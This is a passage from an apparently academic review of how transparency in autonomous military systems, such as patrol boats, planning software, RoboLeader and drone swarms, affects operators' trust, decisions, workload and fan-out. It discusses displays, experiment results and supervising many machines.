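Explainability concerns the reasons for a particular output. For example, an image classifier might highlight the parts of a picture that led it to label a vessel as a fishing boat. This helps answer one level 2 question, but it does not show the operator what the machine will do about the vessel. A machine can be largely transparent even if nobody can explain its image classifier in detail, as long as the display shows when the classifier is unreliable and how its labels affect the plan. The terms overlap in practice. Preece and Cerutti group explanation, accountability and transparency together as forms of assurance for decision-makers who lack technical training and may be using unfamiliar local sensors.

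Auditability means that someone can reconstruct from records what a machine did and why. In 2016 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, listed low auditability among the barriers to trust in autonomous systems, along with low observability, predictability and directability. A detailed log can make a machine auditable even if its operator could not understand it at the time. The operator needs a summary she can read in seconds, while an investigator needs the sensor data, the orders, the software version and a copy of what the display showed. Even a clear display needs to be recorded, because without that copy nobody can judge whether the operator's decision was reasonable.

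Data is visible on a network when authorised people elsewhere can find and open it. A network can show thousands of people a vessel's position without showing any of them the vessel's plan.

### A boat proposes a new patrol route

Suppose an uncrewed boat is patrolling off a naval harbour at night, with orders to identify every small vessel that approaches before 06:00. While following a loop 8 km out, it proposes moving to a channel 3 km out. Its display might show the following (the figures are invented).

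| Information | What the display shows |
|---|---|
| Level 1: plans and status | On outer loop, 8 km from harbour. All systems working. Task: identify small vessels until 06:00. Proposal: move to the channel, 3 km from harbour, at 02:00. Waiting for approval. |
| Level 2: reasoning | Fog forecast for 02:30. Camera range will fall from 4 km to 1 km. The channel is 1.5 km wide, so the camera can cover it. Vessels normally approach through the channel. |
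| Level 3: predictions | Channel: 8 in 10 vessels identified, 10 minutes' warning of a vessel at 10 knots. Outer loop: 5 in 10 identified, 26 minutes' warning. |
| Uncertainty | Forecast is five hours old. Fog may arrive between 01:30 and 04:30. Vessels identified: 6 to 9 in 10 in the channel, 3 to 8 in 10 on the outer loop. Light boats may cross the sandbank at high tide and avoid the channel. |
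| Two-way information | Assumed priority: identification before early warning. Boat steers and identifies vessels. Operator approves route changes. |

With level 1 alone, the operator knows that the boat is working normally and is requesting permission to move, but she has no basis for a decision. The reasons let her compare the fog forecast with a newer one. The predictions show her that moving would shorten the warning time by 16 minutes. The uncertainty weakens the case for moving, because the two ranges overlap and the outer loop may do nearly as well if the fog comes late.

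The last row shows an assumption that she can correct. Suppose the harbour's guard boats need 15 minutes to launch. She enters this as a requirement, and the boat plans again. A vessel at 10 knots covers about 4.6 km in 15 minutes, so the boat proposes a loop 5 km out, which gives 16 minutes' warning. Fewer vessels will come within range of its camera there, and it now predicts that it will identify 6 in 10 vessels. As in the dynamic model, the new requirement changes the plan, the reasons and the predictions.

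### What the operator, commander and maintainer need

The operator has to decide within minutes, perhaps while she watches other craft. If the designers followed Chen and colleagues' suggestion for urgent cases, she would see the proposal and the predictions but not the reasons. That would hide the fog forecast, the item she is most likely to be able to disprove. The display should keep the main reason in view in a few words, such as "fog at 02:30, forecast five hours old", and let her open the others. She also needs controls to approve the move, refuse it or change the requirement.

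The commander is responsible for the whole harbour and does not need to follow the boat's steering. She needs to know that the move would leave the outer waters without a patrol and that the guard boats would have to be ready sooner. The display should also show her whether the change falls within the limits she set and who approved it. She may have to defend the decision to her superiors. Holder and colleagues consider software unsuitable for users who must justify its recommendations if it gives them no access to its assumptions.

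The maintainer usually works after the event. He needs the software version, the condition of the camera, and the forecast and images the boat used, so he can compare its predictions with what happened. If the boat identified only 4 in 10 vessels in the channel, the lens may have been dirty, or the classifier may have been trained on few images of fog. Holder and colleagues suggest that release notes could describe the origin, variety and age of the training data. This matters more for military systems because, they point out, large collections of military training data do not exist.

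In 2021, Chen named the different information needs of users and evaluators as an open research problem. Generating the operator's, commander's and maintainer's views from the same stored data is a sensible precaution against giving them different accounts of why the boat moved. Even then, the record contains only the reasons the boat's software reported, which may not be the ones that determined its choice.

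## Do operators decide better when the machine is transparent?

In most experiments, people who could see a machine's reasons judged its advice better than people who saw only the advice. Adding the machine's predictions and uncertainty helped in some experiments and made no difference in others, and in one experiment a single added detail removed most of the benefit.

Researchers have measured what operators know about the machine, how much they say they trust it, and what they do with its advice. Only their use of the advice shows directly whether they decide better, because an operator may describe a drone's plan perfectly and still approve a bad one. Measuring appropriate reliance requires separate rates for accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, because an operator who approves everything accepts all the good advice but rejects none of the bad.

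### Watching a supply robot

Two experiments on what operators know have featured the Autonomous Squad Member, the experimental robot that carries supplies for infantry. In the first, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested three displays on 45 students, 15 to a display. Each student followed a simulated robot on a map as it travelled with a squad, and answered questions about the robot along the way.

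The first display had four icons for the state of the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications. The second added map zones that marked dangers, such as shelling, radio jamming and rough ground, and areas where conditions favoured the robot. The third added a forecast of the robot's resources at the end of the journey and faded the uncertain zones.

The groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 per cent on the four questions that Boyce and colleagues compared across all three displays. A test that combined the questions showed some difference between the groups, but no difference between any two displays was statistically significant.

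This comparison left out questions that students with the first display lacked the information to answer. For example, those students scored 31 per cent when asked why the robot's resources had fallen, while the groups who could see the danger zones scored about 85 and 79 per cent. That gap shows only that people can report what is on their screen. The forecast and the uncertainty markings again brought no measurable gain over the danger zones alone.

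Trust rose during the experiment only in the group with the second display, from 57 to 61 on a scale from 11 to 77, but this change did not show up on a second questionnaire. The students' workload ratings did not differ significantly between displays.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes a later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues in which every participant used four displays, in varying order, while also watching a virtual landscape for threats. When the robot met an obstacle, the simulation paused and participants answered questions about the robot's status, its reasons and what would happen next.

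| Display | What it added | Awareness of the robot | Trust in the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Location, goal, resources, and what the robot perceived of the squad and its surroundings | Baseline | Baseline |
| 2 | The main motive for its current action, such as saving time | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| 3 | Expected use of resources and time of arrival | Best understanding of the robot's reasons and best predictions of its next state | Highest, and significantly above displays 1 and 2 |
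| 4 | Uncertainty, shown for example as half-transparent blocks for resources the robot might use | No further gain | Slightly lower than display 3, but not significantly |

Participants knew the robot's current status equally well with all four displays, and their workload did not change. The gains in awareness were modest. Differences between displays accounted for about 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in the scores.

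People understood the robot's reasons better when they also saw its predictions, but showing the reasons alone did not help significantly. A prediction may make a reason easier to grasp. For example, if the display shows that the short route would leave the battery almost empty, the operator can see why the robot is taking the long one. The SAT model pairs each kind of information with one level of the operator's awareness, but this result suggests that one kind can support more than one level.

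Neither experiment gave participants a recommendation to accept or refuse. They show that a fuller display can improve a person's understanding of a robot, but not whether that person would then make better choices.

### Choosing between two plans

Evidence on operators' choices comes from IMPACT, a US Department of Defense project on software that plans missions for a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants directed such vehicles with the help of a simulated planner. For each mission, the planner recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a second choice, but Plan B was sometimes better. To recognise those cases, participants had to weigh the speed, sensor coverage and abilities of the vehicles against the commander's intent. They also received four intelligence messages before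 each mission, only two of which were relevant.

Each participant used three displays. The first showed only the plans. The second explained them with a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges showed how factors such as speed and coverage affected the recommendation. The third showed the planner's uncertainty by making the relevant wedges and vehicle icons transparent and adding notes, for example that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain.

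Bhaskara reviewed five studies of transparency and reports the rates for the second and third displays and the gain over the first. The first row below is derived from those figures.

| Display | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Participants who saw only the machine's plans rejected bad advice slightly more often than chance. Showing them its reasons improved both their acceptance of good advice and their rejection of bad advice. Showing uncertainty raised rejection of bad advice by 14 points but hardly changed acceptance of good advice (the two-point difference was not significant). This pattern fits appropriate reliance, since participants who had only become more suspicious would also have rejected more good advice.

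Displaying the planner's uncertainty probably helped because it showed participants which part of the plan to question. An operator who knows only that the planner is often wrong doesn't know which part to check. If the display shows that the planner's estimate of how much fog will slow a vehicle is uncertain, she can consider whether the mission depends on that vehicle arriving quickly.

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis et al., 2020) followed up this experiment with a similar task in which participants defended a base. An early version appeared in 2016 and almost certainly describes the same experiment, so the two publications should count as one. Stowers and colleagues dropped the plans-only display and tested predictions separately from uncertainty. All three displays showed reasons, the second added predictions, and the third added both predictions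 and uncertainty.

Performance was again best with the fullest display. The uncertainty notes in this version also stated the planner's assumption. For example, the time needed to search for a man was unknown, and the planner assumed it would be short. An operator can check such an assumption against what she knows about the area. The experiment did not separate the effect of disclosing uncertainty from the effect of stating the assumption, and stating the assumption may be more useful.

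The follow-up can't confirm that showing operators the machine's reasons helps, because it had no group without them. It also gives weaker support than the first experiment for showing uncertainty. Bhaskara points out that the 2016 version reported no statistical tests for how often operators accepted good advice.

### When an extra detail made decisions worse

The clearest warning against simply adding information comes from two experiments at the US Army Research Laboratory with RoboLeader, a program that directs a group of robots for one person. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether explaining RoboLeader's reasons would reduce complacency, measured by how often people accepted its wrong advice.

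The first experiment had 60 participants, recruited through a university, with an average age of 21. Each supervised a convoy made up of a crewed vehicle, a drone and an uncrewed ground vehicle. They watched camera feeds for threats, read messages from headquarters and answered its questions. Hazards such as fog or heavy traffic appeared as icons on the map of the convoy's route. RoboLeader suggested a detour six times in each of three half-hour missions, and two of the six suggestions were wrong. Participants could identify the wrong ones from the messages from headquarters, which reported whether a hazard was real or had cleared. The only information they had about the detour itself was an assurance that it was at least as safe as the original route.

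Wright and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of 20. The first saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. The second also saw the reason, such as dense fog. The third saw the reason and how long ago RoboLeader had received the information, such as one, four or six hours.

| Average result per person | Recommendation only | With the reason | With the reason and its age |
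|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct choices (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust in RoboLeader (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Time per decision (seconds) | 7.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 |

A participant who accepted every suggestion would have made 12 correct choices. People who saw only the recommendation made about two more, and they accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions. Showing the reason as well cut the acceptance of wrong suggestions by almost two-thirds. Fifteen of the 17 participants who never accepted a wrong suggestion had seen reasons, and six of the eight who accepted all of the wrong ones had seen only the recommendation.

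RoboLeader's reason contained little new information, since all participants could see the fog icon on the map and read the messages from headquarters. It probably helped by telling them which message to check. For example, someone who reads that RoboLeader is avoiding fog can recall that headquarters has just reported the fog gone.

Adding the age of the information raised the number of wrong acceptances from 1.14 to 2.65, which was no longer significantly better than showing no reason. Wright and colleagues attribute this to the age being ambiguous. Fog reported four hours ago may or may not have cleared, and the message did not help participants decide which.

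Wright and colleagues also suggest that the extra information began to overwhelm people, but ambiguity seems the better explanation. Participants who saw the age reported significantly less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason, and did not report more mental demand. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because no group received an additional detail with a clear meaning.

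Designers should cut information if its quantity did the harm, but if ambiguity did, they should say what each item implies. The patrol boat imagined earlier showed that its forecast was five hours old, along with when the fog might arrive and how many vessels it would then identify. RoboLeader's message gave the age of its information without showing what that age implied.

The participants who saw the age also scored better on questions about their surroundings than those who saw only the reason, and there was a trend towards better predictions of the convoy's future as the messages grew longer. But those participants also accepted more bad advice. They may have left the route to RoboLeader and watched the cameras instead. If the experiment had measured only awareness, this group would have looked like a success.

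In the second experiment, participants had information about both the original route and the detour. Seeing RoboLeader's reasons had little overall effect on their complacency, perhaps because they could compare the routes themselves. Adding the age of the information again appeared to worsen performance, and it made participants decide faster.

Personality mattered more in this experiment. Participants had completed a questionnaire on their attitudes to automation, which estimates how prone a person is to complacency. The more and less complacent performed alike when they saw no reasons from the machine, but the less complacent did better when reasons were shown, mainly because the reasons seemed to harm the others' performance. People inclined to trust machines may stop checking when they see a plausible reason.

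An earlier pair of experiments by Wright and other colleagues, which Bhaskara also reviews, had participants guide a squad to its destination while using as few resources as possible. In the second experiment, a robot accompanied the squad. People who saw only colour-coded routes used the most fuel, and those who also saw the reasons behind the ratings used less. People who were also given a graph predicting how each route would affect the whole mission used more fuel than those who saw the reasons without it. The displays made no difference to battery use. The graph added a prediction, the same kind of information that had helped people understand the supply robot.

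### Does a fuller display cost time?

A display that improves decisions may still be useless if it slows down an operator who has only seconds to act. The experiments disagree on whether transparency slows people down. Mercado and colleagues found no difference in response time between their displays, and Wright and colleagues found none with RoboLeader. But in Stowers and colleagues' follow-up, people took significantly longer as the display showed more information. In the second of the squad experiments, participants spent more time at each checkpoint when they had reasons or predictions. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* also mentions a study by Helldin and colleagues of software that classifies targets, in which information about the sensors' accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly but slowed them down and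 increased their workload.

The amount and layout of the information may explain part of the conflicting results. RoboLeader's reasons were a few words long. Mercado and colleagues put much of their explanation into graphics and the vehicle icons on the map. Stowers and colleagues moved most of theirs to a separate panel below the map, with text and sliding scales, so participants had more to read and had to look away from the map. Nobody has compared the two layouts with the same information in each.

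The RoboLeader experiment also gave people little reason to hurry. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, and then the simulation paused until they had chosen. The finding that giving reasons did not slow people down may not hold when a missile is approaching. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested whether time pressure would weaken the benefits of transparency. The suggestion that an operator in a hurry needs only the proposed action and the predicted result was also untested.

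Faster decisions are hard to interpret. Wright and colleagues treat quick acceptance as a sign of complacency because the person has spent less time thinking. Participants who saw the reason for a suggestion took about 6 seconds to accept a wrong one, compared with 8 seconds in the other groups. By that measure they were the most complacent, yet they accepted by far the fewest wrong suggestions. They may have found the reason convincing in those few cases, or they may have processed it faster.

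The findings on workload are more consistent. Mercado and colleagues, Stowers and colleagues, both supply robot experiments and the first RoboLeader experiment found no significant increase, but Helldin's study did find one. These results rest largely on questionnaires in which people rate factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration. Wright and colleagues also tracked eye movements and pupil size, which tend to change with mental effort, and again found no effect, though they had usable recordings from only 36 people.

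Wright and colleagues found no increase in workload, but their study could easily have missed a small one. They calculated that 60 participants gave them an 83 per cent chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect. A small increase may matter to an operator who is already close to her limit.

### Is higher trust a good sign?

Many researchers expected transparency to raise trust, and sometimes it did. Participants in Mercado and colleagues' experiment trusted the planner's recommendations more with the fullest display than with plans alone. Trust in the supply robot was highest when its display included predictions. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, report that adding uncertainty information to an interface did not raise trust further. Stowers and colleagues found that fuller displays increased trust in the planner's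 ability to analyse information.

With RoboLeader, by contrast, the group that saw the reason for each suggestion trusted the program least and made the best decisions. The group that also saw how old the information was trusted it most, significantly more than the first group, and accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions. RoboLeader was wrong one time in three, so some distrust was appropriate.

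The group that made the best decisions also rated the system as significantly less usable than either of the other groups did. A military service that chose a display by asking operators which they liked would have picked one of the two worse versions. Bhaskara reports that in the early version of Stowers and colleagues' experiment, adding uncertainty to the display also lowered its usability ratings, even though people performed best with that version.

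Separate measures of trust in different parts of the machine's work can show differences that a single trust score would blur. Mercado and colleagues used a questionnaire that separated trust in the information from trust in the recommendations. They expected only trust in the recommendations to change between displays, because the planner's supporting information was always accurate but its advice was sometimes wrong, and that is what they found.

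### When is the operator's check worth having?

Operators in these experiments worked with software advisers that were often wrong, which makes human checks easier to justify than they would be with reliable advisers. Simple arithmetic on Mercado and colleagues' results shows how much the error rate matters.

Suppose a share p of recommendations is right, and the operator accepts a share a of the good ones and rejects a share r of the bad ones. If rejecting bad advice always leads to the right plan, her share of correct decisions is pa + (1 − p)r. If she accepted everything, it would be p. Her judgment therefore improves on accepting everything only when p is below r / (r + 1 − a).

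With plans only, where a is 0.76 and r is 0.55, that threshold is about 70 per cent. It rises to 84 per cent with reasons and 88 per cent with uncertainty, so better displays make human review worthwhile for more reliable planners. Above 88 per cent, even participants with the fullest display would have made more correct choices by accepting every plan. These thresholds are rough, because people would probably reject less advice from a planner they knew to be more reliable.

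Counting correct choices also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. Suppose a planner is right 95 times in 100. An operator who performed as Mercado and colleagues' participants did with the fullest display would catch about four of the five bad plans but refuse about ten of the 95 good ones. Her review helps overall only if approving a bad plan does more than two and a half times as much harm as refusing a good one. It surely does in an attack on a possible civilian target, but when an interceptor must launch at once, refusing a good recommendation may lose the ship.

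No experiment described here gave operators an adviser that reliable, so it is unclear whether the same displays would help them catch rare errors. They might not, because reliable systems encourage complacency, and an operator who has approved 95 good plans in a row may no longer read the reasons for the next one.

### Students, simulators and scripted advisers

Nearly all the evidence comes from students or other young civilians. Participants in the RoboLeader experiment trained for about an hour and a half and then worked for about two hours, and the students who watched the supply robot trained for 45 minutes. Trained soldiers might do better with some of the same displays, because they are used to dated intelligence reports and may have learnt when a four-hour-old report is still good. They may also do worse under orders, fatigue and danger, which were absent from the laboratory.

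Even these participants differed widely from one another. In the first RoboLeader experiment, people who were better at rotating objects in their minds noticed more of their surroundings and found more targets. Those with a poor sense of direction reported a higher workload. A service that tests a display only on its best operators may misjudge how well it will work for the rest.

The participants also worked alone with one adviser, whose mistakes the researchers had planned. Each wrong suggestion from RoboLeader came with a message that could expose it, so the experiments tested whether people would use an available clue. In a real headquarters, such a message may be on another service's network or not exist. An operator without one depends much more on what the machine shows about its uncertainty.

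The supporting information from Mercado and colleagues' planner was always correct, so participants never saw a convincing but false reason. The results for people prone to complacency suggest that such a reason could do considerable harm.

A small group of researchers did much of this work. Jessie Chen, who led the development of the SAT model, co-authored the RoboLeader and IMPACT experiments and both supply-robot experiments. This does not make the findings wrong, and her group published the results that count against simple versions of its own theory. But there are few independent replications, and small differences in one experiment often failed to appear in the next.

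Bhaskara, who was outside the group, concluded that showing operators the machine's reasons generally improved their performance, but that higher levels of transparency did not reliably improve it further. She also noted that none of the five studies measured whether transparency gave operators an accurate mental model of the machine, which is how it should work in theory.

The benefit of transparency may also depend on what is automated. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on automated plant control. Transparency improved people's performance in the first two, where the automation controlled individual components, but not in the third, where software carried out whole procedures and had its own displays. An automated valve has few states for an operator to follow, whereas software carrying out a procedure makes a series of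 choices, each dependent on the last. Uncrewed vehicles in a command network are more like the procedural software.

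## Does transparency still help when people supervise many machines?

A display that works for one machine can fail for forty, even if each explanation is clear. If an operator takes ten seconds to read why a drone has changed course, reading forty such explanations takes nearly seven minutes, and by then the earliest ones are out of date. In small experiments, transparency still helped people who supervised two programs, and a summary of a swarm helped people more than a picture of every drone. There is much less evidence for large groups of real machines.

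### Neglect time and interaction time

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once the "fan-out". In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably after its operator stops attending to it, and interaction time, which is how long each intervention takes the operator. They prefer "interaction effort" to "interaction time" because most of the work is mental and hard to time.

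The share of her attention that one robot takes is the interaction time divided by the sum of the two times. If that share is one ninth, she can operate nine robots, so fan-out is the inverse of the share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly unattended for 240 seconds and each intervention takes 30 seconds (these figures are invented). The fan-out, or number of drones one operator can supervise, is 240/30 + 1 = 9. If a fuller display takes 10 seconds longer to read, each intervention takes 40 seconds and the fan-out falls to 7. But if the display also helps the operator understand the drone well enough to leave it alone for 400 seconds, the fan-out rises to 11. Because each intervention takes a third longer, the operator must be able to leave each drone alone a third longer, or 320 seconds, to keep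 the fan-out at 9. To supervise forty drones with the fuller display, she would have to be able to leave each one alone for 26 minutes.

Whether transparency lengthens neglect time depends on why operators intervene. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood initially measured neglect time by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress. This was consistently longer than people actually left the robots alone. Videotapes showed that users redirected robots they saw heading for a dead end, and set short goals because they did not trust the robots to get around small obstacles.

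A display of the robot's planned route could reassure users who intervene out of needless distrust. If the robot is heading for a dead end, the same display should prompt them to intervene sooner. In that case, better transparency may rightly lower the fan-out.

The formula gives an upper limit, for three reasons. The "+ 1" counts the drone that the operator is instructing, which is correct only if that drone keeps working while she does so. If it hovers and waits, the answer in the first example is 8. The formula also leaves out the time a drone spends waiting while she is busy with another. Finally, interaction time grows with the number of machines. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling its situation, solving its problem and entering the command. The first two take longer when there are more robots in more varied situations.

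Designers of displays for many machines should probably concentrate on helping the operator find the machine that needs attention and recall what it is doing. A list that puts the most urgent drone at the top shortens the search, and a one-line reminder of its task saves her from having to work it out again. Detailed reasons help only once she has found the right drone.

A high fan-out is not a goal in itself. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also takes longer to reach its target.

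### Two programs at once

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, tested the effect of supervising two autonomous programs instead of one. One program recommended which uncrewed vehicle to send on a task. The other kept a vessel on a set path, and the operator judged from four readings whether to take over.

In the first experiment, 12 undergraduates did the same total number of tasks in every condition. When they watched two programs at once instead of one, their average workload rating rose from 39.8 to 48.3 and their rating of their own situation awareness fell from 25.0 to 16.6. Supervising two different programs instead of two of the same kind raised workload slightly, from 42.7 to 45.4, and reduced awareness only when students watched both programs at once.

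The second experiment tested transparency with 22 undergraduates. The programs showed either only their recommendations and warnings (level 1 of the SAT model) or their reasoning as well (level 2).

| Average result | Level 1, same type | Level 1, different types | Level 2, same type | Level 2, different types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 40.6 | 43.5 | 35.2 | 37.6 |
| Self-rated awareness | 18.5 | 16.5 | 23.2 | 21.9 |
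| Correct decisions | 75% | 74% | 83% | 81% |

Showing the reasoning improved all three measures, by about the same amount for mixed and matched pairs. The harm from variety was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence for it is weak. But it is still plausible in multi-domain networks, where one person may supervise the Navy's boat and the Army's planning software and need a separate mental model of each.

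The drop in workload is surprising, because transparency left workload unchanged in most single-operator experiments. The design of the displays may explain the drop. All the students had the formulas behind the vehicle program's scores, but only the level 2 display showed the calculation worked out. The level 2 vessel display also analysed the abnormal readings to help with diagnosis. Part of the benefit probably came from software doing work that students would otherwise have done. In terms of the fan-out formula, such a display can shorten an intervention even though it contains more to read.

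### Every drone or a summary of the swarm?

When a swarm has hundreds of drones, no one can follow every drone's plan. Designers can still draw each drone on the map, or they can show one symbol for the whole group.

Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, compared the two. Each participant supervised four simulated swarms of 200 drones over a city and had to get each swarm to the most valuable target in range, twice. The swarms chose targets the way honeybees choose a nest site. Scouts inspected possible targets within 500 metres, then returned to a hub and recruited others to the ones they favoured. Once 30 per cent of a swarm supported a target, the swarm committed to it, and at 50 per cent it moved there. Participants could send ten more drones to investigate a target, tell a swarm to abandon one, or order it to move once support reached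 30 per cent.

One display drew all 800 drones as dots, coloured by what each was doing. The other drew each swarm as a box with four sections, one each for drones that were exploring, favouring a target, committed or moving. The more drones in a state, the brighter its section. This display also shaded each target according to its value and support. With either display, participants could open windows with exact numbers. The analysis covered 56 people, 28 for each display.

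| Average result | Every drone shown | Summary of each swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Best target chosen | 75% | 88% |
| Best target chosen, hard decisions | 66% | 81% |
| Questions on awareness answered correctly | 65% | 90% |
| Time per decision | 4.3 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| Best target chosen by the swarms alone, in simulation | 74% | 75% |

People who saw every drone made decisions faster than the swarms did alone, but chose the best target barely more often. People who saw the summary chose it about 14 points more often than the swarms did alone. The summary probably helped because a swarm's next move depends on how many drones support each target, and the summary showed that number directly. People watching 200 moving dots had to estimate it or open a window to see it.

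The comparison has a serious weakness because the two groups came from different universities and used different software and screens, which may have caused part of the difference. Users of the summary also rated the task as significantly more mentally demanding than the other group did, and they kept so many number windows open that slightly more of their screen was covered. Roundtree and colleagues concluded that the swarm symbol needed improvement, for example by showing only the state with the most support and its target.

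A follow-up by the same group, *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020), combined the two displays with two decision programs. One program let a swarm reach agreement by itself, and the other required the operator to build the agreement. No combination gave the best transparency overall, so a service cannot choose a swarm display without considering the software behind it.

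Earlier experiments suggest that the best display also depends on the task. Roundtree and colleagues cite one in which people steered a swarm towards a goal and away from obstacles, and did worse with abstract displays than with a display that showed every member. In another, operators with a communication delay did as well as operators without one when their display predicted each member's position 20 seconds ahead. This level 3 information helped even though it covered every individual.

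An operator may also need to find a single faulty drone, such as one with a broken camera. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that operators often want access to individual machines to diagnose faults and do not always prefer abstract displays. A sensible design would first show a summary of the swarm, highlight drones that behave unusually, and let the operator select any drone to see its plan and reasons.

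### Workload with a hundred robots

The largest field evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that tested swarms in mock towns at military training sites. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* describes exercises with up to 250 ground and air vehicles at once. A single swarm commander chose a prepared group manoeuvre, called a "play", and made small adjustments to it. The commanders rated their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the final exercise, an algorithm also estimated their workload from sensors they wore.

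Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that the commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. Each overload lasted only a few minutes, according to Oregon State University. IEEE Spectrum reports that controllers were overloaded 3 per cent of the time in one particularly demanding multi-day experiment.

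Three per cent of a two-hour mission is less than four minutes, but it matters when those minutes occur. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes an experiment in which volunteers directed a swarm through a planning system. Their heart rate and skin response rose when a resource was missing and they had to send robots to find an alternative. Both stayed fairly stable when the robots could carry out a task at once. If overload follows the same pattern, operators have the least attention to spare when the software encounters something it cannot handle, which is also when they most need to know its reasons.

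Plays reduce the number of things to supervise, so the OFFSET results also do not mean that a person can follow a hundred separate machines. With the invented figures used earlier, an operator who can manage nine units could manage nine groups of 12 drones, or 108 in all, but only if each group can handle its members' problems without the operator. If every drone needed the operator's help after 240 seconds on average, and their problems arose independently, a group of 12 would need help about every 20 seconds. With 30-second interventions, the fan-out would be 20/30 + 1, or fewer than two groups.

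Plays, which direct a group of machines with a single command, hide individual machines from the commander. Completing the mission does not show that she would have noticed one robot's mistake, such as a drone mislabelling a civilian vehicle. For armed swarms, the display would have to alert her to that drone.

### When the swarm grows or shrinks

In a command network, the number of machines under one operator can change as drones fail or another unit borrows some. Hunt and colleagues tested how such changes affect workload in two online studies with 34 people. Participants watched seven-second clips in which 4 to 24 simulated drones of four colours flew across a map and one vanished. They reported the missing drone's colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

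Ratings for a given swarm size depended on the size of the previous swarm. Compared with when the number had not changed, workload tended to stay higher after a small decrease and to be equal or lower after a small increase. Both effects faded once the number changed by eight or more, but accuracy then fell after increases and improved after decreases. Several participants described large jumps as stressful or disorienting.

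Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones gradually, and sometimes making a large change in swarm size on purpose to clear the workload left over from a bigger swarm. A large increase is risky in the field, because accuracy fell in those cases. The evidence for both suggestions is slight. The patterns come from graphs of averages without significance tests, and software could do the task of spotting a vanished dot. The researchers acknowledge that operators would spend more of their time giving tasks and dealing with new problems.

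### When several operators share the machines

Fan-out describes one operator and her machines. If a second person can also command one of her drones, how long she can leave it alone depends on that person too. A drone that could fly unattended for four minutes may receive a new order from a colleague after one minute.

Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) ran what they believed to be the first study of this problem, *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*. Eighteen students worked in pairs, and each pair directed nine real robots through tablet computers. Each pair had eight minutes to move six objects to a goal area and could score up to eight points. Every pair played four times, once with each version of the interface.

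The plainest version let participants send commands but gave them no information back. The second overlaid information on the robots and objects in the tablet's camera view, including the partner's commands as they happened. The third put panels at the edge of the screen, with a log of the partner's last three actions and a "lock" that participants could place on an object to show that they intended to use it. The fourth combined the second and third.

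Participants rated their understanding of their partner's intentions and actions highest with the combined version, and most of them preferred it. But it ranked below both simpler versions for clarity and for understanding the robots, so adding information about a colleague may make the machines harder to understand. Scores did not differ significantly between versions, so the study does not show that seeing a partner's commands improves results. It could easily have missed a real difference, though, because it had only nine pairs and they improved from game to game.

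If both people commanded the same robot, it followed the order it received last. This rule would be dangerous in a network with delays, because an older order that arrived late would replace a newer one. It also lets one operator unknowingly undo another's work. When a participant moved one robot out of a team that was carrying an object, the rest of the team paused until that robot reached its new position.

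Suppose a battalion operator has sent a drone to watch a bridge until a convoy crosses at 14:20. An air defence operator sees the drone circling and wants it to inspect a ridge. To judge whether he can take it, he needs to know who gave the current order, why, and when it ends, which a log entry such as "move to bridge" does not show. Before he sends his own order, the display should also show him that it would interrupt the only view of the bridge. If he has the authority and redirects the drone, the battalion operator needs to know at once that her order has been replaced, by whom, and when the drone will return.

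The SAT levels, applied to a colleague's instruction instead of a machine's decision, cover the current task, the reason for it and the expected consequences of changing it. A lock also provides useful information about what the colleague intends to do next. The lock needs an expiry time, or an operator who forgets about a drone could keep everyone else from using it.

Showing all of this for every shared machine would recreate the problem of forty displays. An operator needs the details only for a machine she has selected or already relies on, and an alert only when someone else's order affects her task.

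## Why is transparency said to make a force more effective?

The military argument for transparency has five steps. Operators understand a transparent machine better, so their trust matches its reliability. They therefore accept its good advice and reject its bad advice, which makes their decisions more accurate, faster or both. A force in which many people make such decisions wins more engagements. This last step concerns force effectiveness, meaning how well the whole force achieves its mission.

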